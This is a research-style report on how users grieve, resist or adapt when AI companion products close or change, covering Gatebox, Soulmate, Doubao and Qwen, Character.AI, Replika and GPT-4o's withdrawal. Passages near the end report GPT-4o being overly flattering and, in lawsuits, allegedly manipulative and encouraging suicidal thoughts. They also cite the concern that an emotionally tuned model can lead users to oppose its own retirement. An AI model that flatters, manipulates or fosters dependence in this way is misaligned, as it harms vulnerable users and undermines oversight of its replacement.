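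In its listing for the replacement, *Gatebox Mass Production Model GTBX-100JP*, the retailer HLJ names only one character, Hikari, and promises more in the future. SoraNews24 calls what is presumably the same machine the GTBX-1000. Its video system could show a wider range of characters, so the hardware probably didn't keep Miku out. Crypton owned the character, and Gatebox may have needed a new agreement or a new version of her software, but none of the reports gives a reason.

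According to both the retailer's text and Air Mail's account, the new device came with Hikari. Kondo lost Miku, so the replacement evidently did not include her in the spring of 2020. The offer therefore let owners who lived with Hikari keep her on a better machine, while those who lived with Miku would get a different character. It is uncertain whether Gatebox added Miku later.

Gatebox had advertised someone to live with, but it treated the loss of that companion as a hardware problem. It gave owners at least three months' notice and a new device free of charge. That was a generous remedy for a faulty appliance, and owners who used theirs mainly for the weather forecast had little to complain about.

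Gatebox could provide Miku only as long as it ran the network service and had the character to offer. For Kondo this lasted about two years, which works out at roughly 12,400 yen a month for the device alone. None of the reports mentions a promise about how long Miku would be available. Kondo had said in 2018 that two-dimensional characters can't cheat, age or die, which was true of Miku, but the machine that let her answer him could stop doing so. A plain statement at the time of sale that Miku might be gone in two years would have been more useful to him than a notice that she was artificial.

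### Life after the device

Kondo told Orato that he cried, wrote a farewell message on a blog and felt lonely again for a few days. He then decided that Miku "wasn't inside the device" and lived in his own mind, where he could keep her alive without it. Orato isn't reliable on every detail. It dates the wedding to 11 December 2018, a month after newspapers had covered it, and places Kondo's job at a ministry, while other reports place it in a school. Kondo was also looking back over four years, but every later report describes him as still committed to Miku.

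He now lives with a life-size Miku doll. He seems to have ordered it in 2019, before the service closed, although Orato says he bought it because the projection had stopped. When the service closed, he already had her at home in several forms, including the doll and the stuffed toy from the wedding. In *Japan*, a report for Deutsche Welle, Ryall (2023) writes that on a typical day Kondo has breakfast with the doll, goes to work, and calls out "I'm home" in the evening, though she doesn't reply. At weekends he takes her out in his car and uses a wheelchair to move her around. He told Ryall that being with her had made him mentally stronger, and he has since founded a small association for other people who love fictional characters.

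His routine is much the same as it was with Gatebox. He leaves for work, comes home and greets Miku, but she is now a doll and he supplies both sides of the exchange. He told Orato that he sees in the doll's eyes a longing for his return. But the doll can't replace everything he lost. He told Jozuka in 2018 that when he talked to Miku his face changed and he felt something, and according to the New York Times he still hoped to be reunited with her someday.

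### Why the bond outlasted the service

Gatebox never controlled Miku herself. In *Wataru Sasaki*, an interview with her creator, Yamana (2018) explains that huge numbers of users have uploaded songs and videos they made with the software. An annual event with concerts drew 30,000 visitors in 2017. She has toured with Lady Gaga, according to The Japan Times, and Good Smile Company has made more than a hundred different Miku figures in a single product line. More than six years after the Gatebox service ended, a concert combining her with Pokémon came out on Blu-ray, according to Famitsu's *【ポケミク】企画陣インタビュー* (2026).

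Kondo had also loved Miku for ten years without any replies, so he was used to her silence. Someone who first met her through Gatebox might have found a silent doll much harder to accept. By 2020 he was also well known as her husband and had given many interviews about the marriage. That made it hard for him to announce that his feelings had faded, so his public statements may make the bond look steadier than it was. All of these explanations apply to Kondo, so his case can't separate them.

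A single case can show that something happens and how it came about, but not how often it happens. Kondo's case shows that a user's attachment can continue after a company ends the service, and that a replacement device may not help someone who is attached to the character. Other Gatebox owners lost Miku at noon on the same day, but reporters followed the one who had held a wedding. An owner who wasn't upset would not have made the news, and one who took it much worse than Kondo might not have told anyone.

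Ryall cites a 2017 Japanese study in which more than 10% of people aged 16 to 29 had had romantic feelings for an anime or game character. Hardly any of them can have owned a Gatebox, and the survey doesn't show how they would have coped with losing one.

### Klaus, a partner who runs on ChatGPT

Some people wanted more than Gatebox could do. Masato Kato, a tarot reader in Osaka who had married an anime heroine in October 2018, told Jozuka he hoped technology would one day let the couple have discussions and help each other improve. ChatGPT can produce that kind of discussion, which a scripted character can't. Kato also said he would respect the heroine's wishes if she ever wanted to break up.

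Yurina Noguchi, a 32-year-old call centre operator, held a wedding in Okayama in 2025 with Klaus, a persona that runs on ChatGPT. Metropolis' *Woman Marries ChatGPT AI Character After He Proposed* (2026) reports that she had been engaged to a man and ended the engagement after asking ChatGPT for advice about the relationship. Later, almost on a whim, she asked ChatGPT whether it knew Klaus, a handsome character from a video game. She adjusted the way it spoke by trial and error until it sounded very like him. They grew closer, and in her account he eventually proposed.

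At the ceremony she wore augmented-reality glasses, which add computer images to what the wearer sees. Klaus appeared on a phone propped on a small easel, and because he had no voice, a wedding planner read out the vows the AI had written. The vows included a question about how someone "living inside a screen" had come to know such deep love.

Klaus exists partly outside ChatGPT, because he was a game character first. If OpenAI retired the model, Noguchi could still play the game again and look at pictures of him. But the Klaus who proposed to her was the ChatGPT version, which depends on a model that OpenAI can replace and on the way of speaking she got it to adopt.

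Kondo was in a better position, even though his device was far more primitive. It gave only a few stock replies, so losing them left him with nearly everything that made her Miku. A better conversational partner leaves less for the user to imagine, and Noguchi would presumably find it harder to supply Klaus's side of the conversation herself. This is a guess based on two people, neither of whom has been through the other's situation, but it suggests that developers shouldn't cite Kondo as proof that people can manage perfectly well after a companion service closes.

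### Funerals for robot dogs

Sony's AIBO, a robot dog launched in 1999, is a different case because it was a physical object that Sony could not turn off by closing a service. White and Galbraith, drawing on earlier research in their Anthropology News article, describe how middle-aged women in particular took to it, which the engineers could hardly have anticipated. The women met other owners to swap stories and tricks, and they dressed the dogs in clothes that got caught in the moving joints, to the engineers' dismay.

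Sony stopped making its AIBO robot dogs in 2006. The dogs people already owned kept working, then failed one by one as their motors and joints wore out. Spare parts and someone willing to repair the dogs would have helped their owners more than a promise to keep a server running.

Some owners regarded their AIBOs as members of the family and held Buddhist funerals for them. Kofukuji, a temple in rural Chiba, east of Tokyo, has hosted several of these services. The funerals gave owners a set time to say goodbye together to something other people might have told them to throw away. Kondo, by contrast, said goodbye alone before work and then wrote about it on a blog.

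These services show that a person can mourn a machine that has never spoken a sentence or claimed to love anyone. We can't tell from them how many AIBO owners grieved, because those who had forgotten about their robot dogs had no reason to come.

Sony brought AIBO back in 2018. A former Sony executive, speaking at one of the Kofukuji services, suggested that AIBO's popularity after production ended was one reason. The new dog had updated AI and what Sony called a "lovable quality" that draws people in without their knowing it. An owner who had already buried her old AIBO could buy the new one, but she would be starting again with a different dog, much as Kondo would have been with Hikari.

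## What users reported when a companion service closed

In the days before and after the companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023, 58 of its users answered open-ended questions from Jaime Banks, a Syracuse University researcher who studies how people relate to machines. Banks asked about the loss itself, what they had decided to do about it and how they were coping, and reported the results in *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024).

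### The last days of Soulmate

Most of the 58 users found the loss emotionally and technically complicated and described it as a death, some metaphorically and some literally. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who review the study, say that users alternated between seeing the closure as the retirement of old software, the end of a relationship and a death. The Syracuse University School of Information Studies reports that a few people were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught and relied on other users in online forums for support.

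Many users prepared for the shutdown together with their companion. *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that some of Banks's respondents explained to the companion what was about to happen, while others deliberately distanced themselves from it. One planned a final scene in which the two sat on a sofa holding hands until the server shut down.

Futurism describes two users who consulted their companions and made opposite choices about recreating them. Coyote asked her companion, Allur, whether she should recreate him on another app. The chatbot told her not to, and the day before the shutdown she mourned him with a ritual she had made up. When Mike Hepp learned of the closure, he questioned his companion, Sam, and used the conversation to build an imitation on another app. Coyote seems to have taken the reply as Allur's own wish, but she might have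 got a different answer if she had worded the question differently. A company that scripted these last conversations could push users towards either choice.

Like Hepp, most of Banks's respondents coped by saving the persona so that they could rebuild it elsewhere. Many of those who spoke of a death were therefore also planning to bring the companion back.

Banks's study has a great advantage in that she asked people about the loss while it was happening, so they didn't have to rely on memory. That timing also means the study can't show how they felt six months later, or whether the copies satisfied them. Nor does it show what share of all Soulmate users grieved, because people who cared about the app were more likely to answer a survey about losing it. Some of them had already left Replika for Soulmate because Replika's owner removed sexual role-play.

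### Why users keep trying to repair a companion

The urge to rebuild also appears in the Reddit posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied. They collected 830,448 posts from five forums, mostly about Character.AI and Replika, and kept 307,717 after removing deleted and empty ones. A language model, GPT-5 mini, picked out 86,551 that seemed to be about the disruption or end of a bond with a companion. The researchers read about 800 of these closely, in rounds of roughly a hundred, and stopped when two rounds in a row added nothing new to their categories.

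The figure of 86,551 relevant posts is probably much too high. The two lead researchers had first read a random 500 posts and agreed that 50 were relevant. The model flagged 68 of the same 500, 27 of them wrongly. In the full collection it flagged 28% of posts, twice its rate in the test, and that gap is too big to be chance. If the researchers' rate of one in ten holds throughout, about 31,000 posts were relevant. This hardly affects the close reading, because the researchers discarded irrelevant posts as they went, but 86,551 is not a reliable count of people who lost a companion.

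The main finding is that many users think of the companion as separate from the platform that runs it. One wrote of their companion, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." Others talked of extracting a companion's "essence" from old chats and carrying it to a new service. Users who think this way tend to blame the company rather than the companion when something changes. They describe the companion as trapped, possessed or torn apart by people at the company, but still there underneath.

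Users who thought the loss was reversible had a reason to keep trying. They asked for help, pasted old conversations into new systems and tried again when the result disappointed them. One user kept feeding archived conversations, letters and memories to a new model, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction. Users who thought the loss was final more often looked back on the relationship, accepted what had happened or moved on. Using the word "death" didn't mean that a user thought the loss was final, since some who used it also reported a successful "reincarnation" on Google's Gemini.

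Poonsiriwong and colleagues explain the repeated repairs as a response to ambiguous loss, a concept from the family researcher Pauline Boss. Uncertainty about whether the companion is gone makes it hard to grieve. The concept fits a companion that still answers to its name after an update. Even when a service closes completely, users can save a persona as text and give it to another model, so it remains unclear whether the companion is gone or could return in a better copy.

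The paper's summary table doesn't match this account. It sorts the posts into seven patterns. For six of them, the usual response is to try to fix the companion and get stuck, and the seventh adds only that some people move on. But according to the text, people who saw the companion itself as permanently changed tended towards acceptance, and people who ended the relationship themselves made fewer attempts at repair. The table also lists the finality of user-chosen endings as ambiguous, while in the text those users knew exactly how final the ending was. The quoted posts, the abstract and the conclusion all support the text, so the most likely explanation is a mistake in the table. The paper doesn't give the number of posts for each pattern, so readers can't use the counts to check.

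Even if the text is right, belief in reversibility may not cause the repair attempts. Someone who badly wants a companion back will look for reasons to think it possible. Forum posts probably also exaggerate the link, because users who hope for a fix are more likely to ask for help than those who have given up. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, because they note that users stated their beliefs about reversibility openly when asking for help but left them to be inferred in posts that looked back.

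The calmer endings that users chose themselves are open to a similar doubt. One person followed strict rules after leaving, with no last message and no replacement character. Another said the companion had helped them realise they were transgender, and left to live that life offline. Both already had reasons to leave. A company can't give its users the same experience just by adding a farewell button, since most of them won't want to leave when the service closes.

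The researchers' evidence also bears only indirectly on closures. They counted shutdowns as relevant, but the events behind their seven patterns are updates, new restrictions, technical errors and users' own decisions. Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT were all still running when the researchers collected the posts.

### Four proposals for a better ending

Poonsiriwong and colleagues drew sample screens for an app that would handle endings better. The companion in them is a small cloud, chosen because people know that clouds form and disperse. Their four proposals are:

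- **Closure.** When a user has made some progress, such as contacting a friend despite being anxious, the app invites them to end the connection. The companion describes the relationship as having a beginning, a middle and an end, and users can join a shared farewell.
- **Restoration.** After the ending, the app goes over what the user learned and suggests something new. This follows a theory that people grieve best when they alternate between facing the loss and attending to the rest of their lives.
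- **Practice.** The app presents role-play as rehearsal for a real conversation, labels it clearly, keeps an exit button in view and afterwards asks what the user learned.
- **Relatedness.** The app suggests writing to a friend the user hasn't spoken to for a while, and provides a box to write the message in.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not test any of these with users. The first, a cloud that proposes parting because its user is doing well, might hurt some people in the same way as a breakup. In one of the seven patterns the researchers identified, users believed that the companion had broken up with them, and the emotion in their posts ranged from moderate to intense. The fourth assumes that the user has a friend to write to, and the researchers concede that some users may not have one.

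All four would also need to be in place long before a closure, and they suit a user who is nearly ready to leave. The paper's shorter advice to companies is more useful when a service has to end on a fixed date. It recommends assessing the effect on users beforehand, letting the companion acknowledge the coming change in conversation, withdrawing features gradually and letting users export their records in an open format. Exported chat records can help someone make sense of a relationship that is over, but they may also work against the paper's aim, since the user in the cycle of repairs kept feeding such records to new models.

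### Twelve days' notice in China

In July 2026, two of China's biggest AI apps closed the features that let users build their own characters. ByteDance told Doubao users on 3 July that the characters would go offline on the 15th, the day new rules on humanlike AI services took effect. Alibaba announced a day later that Qwen would disable humanlike and user-made characters on 10 July and the rest by the 15th, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026).

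Doubao users had twelve days' notice before their characters stopped answering on 15 July, and Qwen users had about six. The difference was smaller than Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* suggests when it contrasts Qwen's immediate shutdown with a three-month grace period at Doubao. During that period, which ended on 15 October, Doubao users could read and save their old conversations but not continue them.

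Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming, had a Doubao companion in the form of Scaramouche, a character from the video game Genshin Impact. She had talked to him for most of two years, sometimes for more than five hours a day. She told Sixth Tone that she could understand the commercial and legal reasons for the closure but not its bluntness. On their last day they reminisced about watching fireworks and cooking together, and she promised to find him again. Afterwards she kept scrolling through screenshots of their chats. She also built similar characters on other platforms and looked for traces of him in each one, but found that none of them matched him.

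Scaramouche, like Yurina Noguchi's Klaus, exists in a video game, but Li was searching for the version that had talked to her. Her case fits the suspicion that a partner who converses well is harder to recreate from memory than Kondo's Miku was. However, it is only one case, and Li was speaking about two months after the closure, whereas years had passed for Kondo.

A user named Chen had modelled her character on a former boyfriend and uploaded recordings of his voice. She and the character exchanged more than 35,000 messages. She said the chatting had become an addiction that made her cling to the past, but she felt a wave of grief when the service closed and would willingly pay to have the character back. A third user, Wang, who had few friends at school, said that life had gradually become boring.

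The new rules did not ban companions. 刘, 任 and 陈 (2026), in *你的聊天“搭子”即将下线，AI情感陪伴产品断连倒计时*, a report for the Economic Observer, found that MiniMax, which runs a popular companion app, planned no major changes. A ByteDance employee told them that the rules directly caused Doubao's decision, because the company could not review so many user-made characters. Some users had started romances with characters meant for practising a spoken language. Yicai's *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能* (2026) reports that users asked for a paid option, or for identity checks to keep children out. Stanciuc's *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (2026) reports that some suspected the real motive was the birth rate. Ma and Zhang's *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (2026) notes that others, on the social network Weibo, saw the closures as a sensible business decision.

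Nobody knows how many people felt as Li did. Doubao had more than 8 million user-made characters in May 2024, when the app was far smaller, and Sixth Tone could find no later figure. A founder who closed his companion company in 2025 told 刘 and colleagues that most users did not form very deep ties. He said many opened one character after another and typed a line or two, or nothing. His failure to make money from these users may have influenced his view, but he had seen usage data for the wider user base as well as complaints from a few people.

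### The transfer to Maoxiang

According to 刘 and colleagues, ByteDance was the only company to offer users a transfer. Users could move some of a character's data to Maoxiang, a separate companion app that ByteDance also owns, but not the memory of past conversations. However, IT之家 reported in *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026) that Doubao's in-app notice recommended Maoxiang only as a place to create new characters.

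Saving the conversations was slow because Doubao had no way to export them all at once. It advised users to take screenshots or share selected messages as text. One woman who had used a character for over a year estimated she had tens of thousands of messages, which she would have had to scroll through and select one by one.

The users who described the move to Maoxiang were disappointed. Tang, who used Doubao to develop stories about characters she had invented, told Sixth Tone that Maoxiang had advertisements and that its AI easily slipped out of character, and she gave up. Another user gave up partly because the app showed after 15 or 20 minutes that her "energy" had run out, and she had to wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe for 25 yuan a month. 爱范儿 reported that when people rebuilt characters on Maoxiang or elsewhere, the characters' voice, reasoning and memory had all changed.

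Some of these complaints would have been much easier to fix than others. Preserving a character's manner on a new app would have taken substantial engineering work. Lifting the advertisements and time limits for people who had just lost a partner would have taken almost no engineering, though ByteDance would have lost some revenue.

All of these users spoke before ByteDance's 15 October deadline for saving data, so their accounts can't show whether losing the old conversations made the grief worse or made it easier to stop searching. Both seem possible. From July to October, a Doubao user could read everything her partner had written to her but get no reply, which made the loss very ambiguous.

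### Notice, farewells and transfers compared

If Character.AI closes, it may be the largest closure of all. On 12 October 2026 the company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy and would wind down the platform if nobody bought it as a going concern. Subscriptions continued, and users could export their data. On 2 December it announced a buyer in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Accounts, characters and chat histories are to pass to the new owner without interruption, except for those of users under 18. A court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The deal covers 21 million accounts, and state regulators are objecting to it, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

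| Service | Notice before the last conversation | What users could keep | Where the companion could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatebox's Miku, 2020 | At least three months | The old device, without the service | Nowhere; the free new device came with another character |
| Soulmate, 2023 | At least some days | Whatever they copied out themselves | Other apps, if the user rebuilt it |
| Qwen, 2026 | About six days for user-made characters | Chats copied, captured or exported before the closure | Other apps, if the user rebuilt it |
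| Doubao, 2026 | Twelve days | Screenshots or selected text, until 15 October | Maoxiang, without its memory of past chats |
| Character.AI, 2026 | Still running about eight weeks after the bankruptcy notice | Exported data | A new owner, if the court approves; not for under-18s |

A sale like Character.AI's transfers the models, characters and chats to the buyer together, whereas the move to Maoxiang separated them. A companion should therefore sound the same on the first day after the sale, but the new owner can then change whatever it likes. The buyer has promised to maintain safety and privacy standards, but the announcement includes no promise to keep the characters as they are.

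All of these services gave users at least a few days for a last conversation, and users spent that time very differently. Some Soulmate users staged a farewell, while others withdrew early. Li refused to call her last conversation a farewell. Longer notice would presumably give people more choice about how to part, but it might also prolong their dread. Banks's respondents all faced the same closing date, so their accounts can't show which effect is stronger.

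The table also doesn't show which measure reduces harm. Gatebox gave the longest notice before a definite end, but if Kondo coped better than Li, his earlier years with a silent Miku may explain that better than the notice does. The services differ in country, price and type of user, and each company used a different combination of measures. None of these accounts includes answers to the same questions about distress from before and after a closure. They probably overrepresent distressed users, because reporters look for people who are grieving, and users who were happy after moving to Maoxiang had little reason to join a protest about the move.

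Qwen and Doubao come closest to a fair comparison. They closed within days of each other, in the same country and under the same rules, but only Doubao offered an archive and a transfer. A survey asking users of both the same questions in June, August and November might have shown whether the archive and transfer together helped. The next company to close a companion service could learn more by giving a randomly chosen half of its users bulk export or a farewell feature two weeks before the rest, and asking everyone how they were during those two weeks. It would have to give the second group the same tools well before the service closed, since withholding them altogether for a study would be hard to justify.

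## What users reported when a companion was changed

After 13 February 2026, someone who had spent a year talking to GPT-4o in ChatGPT could still open the old conversation and continue it. The earlier messages were still there, including the name the user had chosen for the companion, but a newer model wrote the replies. OpenAI had moved existing conversations to its current models, according to its customer notice *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

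This kind of loss is harder to judge than a shutdown, since the company can say that nothing has ended. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) sorts disruptions to AI companions by what changes, and calls this one "model-level change", where the user can still reach the companion but the model behind it behaves differently. It counts four such events, including Character.AI's move to a model called PipSqueak 2, and notes that companies often present them as ordinary product development.

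### GPT-4o's two withdrawals

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest run in the comparison in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which excludes the original model. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI reversed the change within days. *Disrupted Companionship* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged that altering the model's default personality could distress people.

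On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. In the launch demonstration, staff had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model, but only for paying subscribers.

OpenAI (2026) gave fifteen days' notice of the second withdrawal, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said subscribers had wanted the model back the previous August because they needed time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had better personalities, stronger support for creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

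The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted the model. If it covers all ChatGPT users, it includes those on the free plan, who were the majority and could not have chosen GPT-4o. Even so, 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. The figure also doesn't separate people who picked the model for drafting emails from those who thought of it as a husband.

Moving to a newer model didn't give users stability either. OpenAI said it had improved two newer models with these users in mind, but it removed one of them, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after removing GPT-4o.

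### What remained for developers

If GPT-4o stayed available through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build apps on its models, a user could in principle rebuild a companion in another app that used GPT-4o. Reports differ on whether it did. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* suggests that it didn't, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) also dates the end of API access to that month. But OpenAI said in its January notice that there would be no API changes "at this time", and The Decoder likewise reported that the retired models would stay in the API for now.

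The reports disagree because OpenAI offered several versions of GPT-4o. ChatGPT used one called chatgpt-4o-latest. On 18 November 2025, OpenAI announced that it would remove this version the following February, according to *Deprecations*, its running record for developers. Fixed versions from 2024 remained available. The oldest was due to be removed on 23 October, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), and the rest on 14 January, according to its *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

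| Where people could use GPT-4o | Last date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free plan | 7 August 2025 |
| ChatGPT, paid plans | 13 February 2026 |
| API, the version used in ChatGPT | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom chatbots on business and education plans | 3 April 2026 |
| API, fixed version from May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| API, remaining fixed versions | 14 January 2027 (planned) |

The fixed versions of GPT-4o were of limited use to attached users because the newest one, according to Wu, dates from November 2024. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it planned to release a fixed version of the improved ChatGPT model, but it hasn't done so. The GPT-4o that people had known since spring 2025 therefore left the API four days after it left ChatGPT, and anyone rebuilding a companion afterwards had to use an earlier version with a somewhat different manner.

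### Lost companionship and lost choice in #Keep4o

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected the 1,482 English-language posts on X, from 381 accounts, that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post, developed ten categories from them, and then coded all the posts independently. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it in practical ways. The 6% that did both are counted in each figure. Most posts, 59%, fitted none of the ten categories.

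Some of the attached users thought their companion was inseparable from the model. One wrote of a persona called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had lost a friend called Hugh overnight and wished for a chance to say goodbye.

The 13% figure overstates how practical the protest was, because Lai's codebook classifies posts about feeling respected, validated and understood as practical reliance. There were 143 such posts and only 55 about productivity.

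Lai measured lost choice separately, because someone could both mourn a companion and resent having had no say. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai used lists of phrases such as "no option" and "forced", but these missed most of the relevant posts. The two researchers had also judged every post by hand. The accuracy figures Lai reports for the phrase lists imply that this hand review found about 340 posts, or 23%, that explicitly said OpenAI had removed a choice or forced a change on people. By that count, lost choice came up nearly as often as lost companionship.

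Of the 31 posts that used coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15% of the others. They were no more likely to express grief. Lai concludes that the coercive removal of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. Her evidence for that is thin, because it depends on 31 posts and the two phrase lists overlap in meaning. For example, "removed without consent" counts as coercion, while "consent" counts as a claim about rights. Posts from a nine-day period also can't show whether the sense of coercion came before the protest. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

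Wu studied the same protest over a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, using 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. In a check on 200 posts, a human researcher's judgements about reasons agreed moderately well with those of five models. Wu has not yet done the same check for users' demands, so the figures on demands are rougher.

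### Andrea and Xander

*Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) follows "Andrea", a middle-aged autistic businesswoman whom Hollis met through the Replika forum on Reddit. The two exchanged emails and direct messages from May to October 2025. Andrea described her Replika companion, Xander, as her first real friendship in decades. She and Xander communicated in writing, which she preferred, and with him she could drop the social scripts she kept up at work. She could also imagine his touch without the sensory overload that physical contact gives her.

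An update changed how Xander spoke, his gender, his memory and his relationship to Andrea. A reset preserved only his name. Andrea tried prompts that other users had shared and fed in old conversation logs, then turned to ChatGPT, Nomi and Gemini, but she couldn't connect with any of them in the same way. She refused to delete Xander and kept paying for subscriptions while trying to get refunds for them.

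Hollis calls this disenfranchised grief, meaning grief that other people don't accept as legitimate. Andrea told her, "I try not to cry in front of my husband." Even Andrea's therapist, who specialised in grief, recognised her grief only some of the time.

Like Kondo's story, this one can't show how common such grief is, and Hollis had little way to verify what Andrea told her. But the details suggest the update went wrong, because Replika had no obvious reason to change a companion's gender and relationship status. If so, the case is more relevant to how a company repairs its mistakes than to whether it may improve its models.

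Hollis's proposals include about thirty days' notice before a substantial personality change, the option to stay on an older version, records users can take with them, and information on where to find grief support. Staying on an older version would have helped Andrea most. Notice would have done little for her if the change was a fault, since the company would not have known to announce it.

### Twenty-nine Replika users

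For a study in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*, researchers asked 29 people in romantic relationships with a Replika open-ended questions. The participants were 20 men and 9 women aged 16 to 72, according to Sex and Psychology. The researchers found them in online Replika communities, according to PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children*. The researchers wanted to know how commitment holds up when the partner changes, and their example was Replika's removal of erotic role play in 2023, a change later reversed.

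Researchers describe what followed these changes as "relational turbulence", a term from research on human couples for the upheaval that a major change can bring. Some participants had emotional breakdowns when their partner's behaviour abruptly changed, according to The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies*. Participants saw these relationships as serious commitments. They had role-played weddings and pregnancies, and one man called his Replika his wife and said he could not live happily without her.

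The participants still considered themselves to be in a relationship when they answered, so a bond can survive a change that causes great distress. Their answers don't show how often this happens, because someone who had left Replika over the change would probably not have been in those communities or described themselves as having a partner. Some of the relationships may also have survived because the feature returned. GPT-4o's subscribers also got the model back in August 2025, and seeing a protest succeed may have made the second withdrawal harder for them to accept.

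### What users objected to

Many users disliked the new behaviour itself. Participant P19 in the interview study *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) found "no compassion" and "no warmth" in GPT-5, a judgement that *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who over-rely on companion chatbots, described an update as "an unwanted breakup". Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, 42% called for access to GPT-4o to be kept or restored, while only about 1% called for compensation or similar redress.

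Lack of notice seems to have mattered less. OpenAI gave users no warning in August and fifteen days in January, yet the number of posts peaked around the second withdrawal. The two withdrawals aren't directly comparable, because protesters had six months to organise before the second, which also looked final. But only 12% of the posts that made a demand asked for a fairer transition, which included notice, time to migrate and adequate replacements. Notice still has some value to people like Hugh's friend, who wanted a last conversation more than any explanation OpenAI could have given.

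Objections to losing a choice are hard to separate from dislike of the new model, since people seldom miss a choice they would never have used. But some users did object on principle. Wu found 2,284 posts that gave users' rights as the only reason for keeping GPT-4o. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) notes that users typically can't refuse an update or see a record of what it changed. Keeping old models running costs money, but a short, accurate record of changes would cost very little, and Andrea could have learned from it whether Replika had altered Xander on purpose.

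The evidence on broken assurances is weaker. After the August protest, The Verge reported that ChatGPT would no longer remove old models without warning, and OpenAI did give a warning. When OpenAI announced the API removal in November, a spokesperson stressed to VentureBeat that there was no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but the company announced one about two months later. It had not promised to keep the model, but a subscriber could easily have felt reassured. The unfulfilled plan for a fixed version comes closer to a broken assurance, though OpenAI had called it only a plan.

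Neither Lai nor Wu counted complaints about broken promises separately. The most common demand in Wu's collection was for accountability, which includes explaining major changes and responding to users' concerns. It appeared in 46% of the posts that made a demand. Many protesters apparently wanted OpenAI to justify the decision as well as reverse it.

### The case for withdrawing GPT-4o

Other people believe OpenAI released GPT-4o too soon. On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released the model early despite internal warnings that it was too flattering and psychologically manipulative, according to *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた* on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese site that records incidents at AI companies and lists the cases as ongoing.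 In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, claiming that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market without proper testing and that the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026).

These are allegations. GPT-4o was the default for well over a year, so it would feature in many lawsuits from that period even if it were no riskier than the models before and after it.

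If the allegations are right, however, the case for withdrawal is strong, because someone in a suicidal crisis could die because a chatbot agreed with them, which is worse than an attached user losing a companion. Agreeableness may have produced both the attachment and the danger. Two people interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* described AI companions as "yes men" and said they had to ask explicitly for criticism. A developer may not be able to make a companion less agreeable without changing the character its users love.

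*Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who treats the attachment itself as a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. P19 would partly have agreed, having said of their own emotional dependence on ChatGPT, "I am not blind." But discounting every protest on these grounds would be unfair, because people can also be sorry to lose a good therapist, and the company could then treat any complaint as a symptom of attachment. In Wu's collection, 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to stigmatising portrayals, such as descriptions of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional.

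In its January notice retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI cited low use and better replacements but did not mention danger, although it had earlier presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o in reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". In November 2025, a member of its technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. According to Wu, the post was later deleted.

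OpenAI's actions also suggest that the danger was not urgent. In August it returned GPT-4o to subscribers who had protested, probably including many of the most attached, and let them keep it for six months. Its decision to give businesses and developers access for longer is easier to defend, because they are less likely to use the model as a partner and can add their own safeguards.

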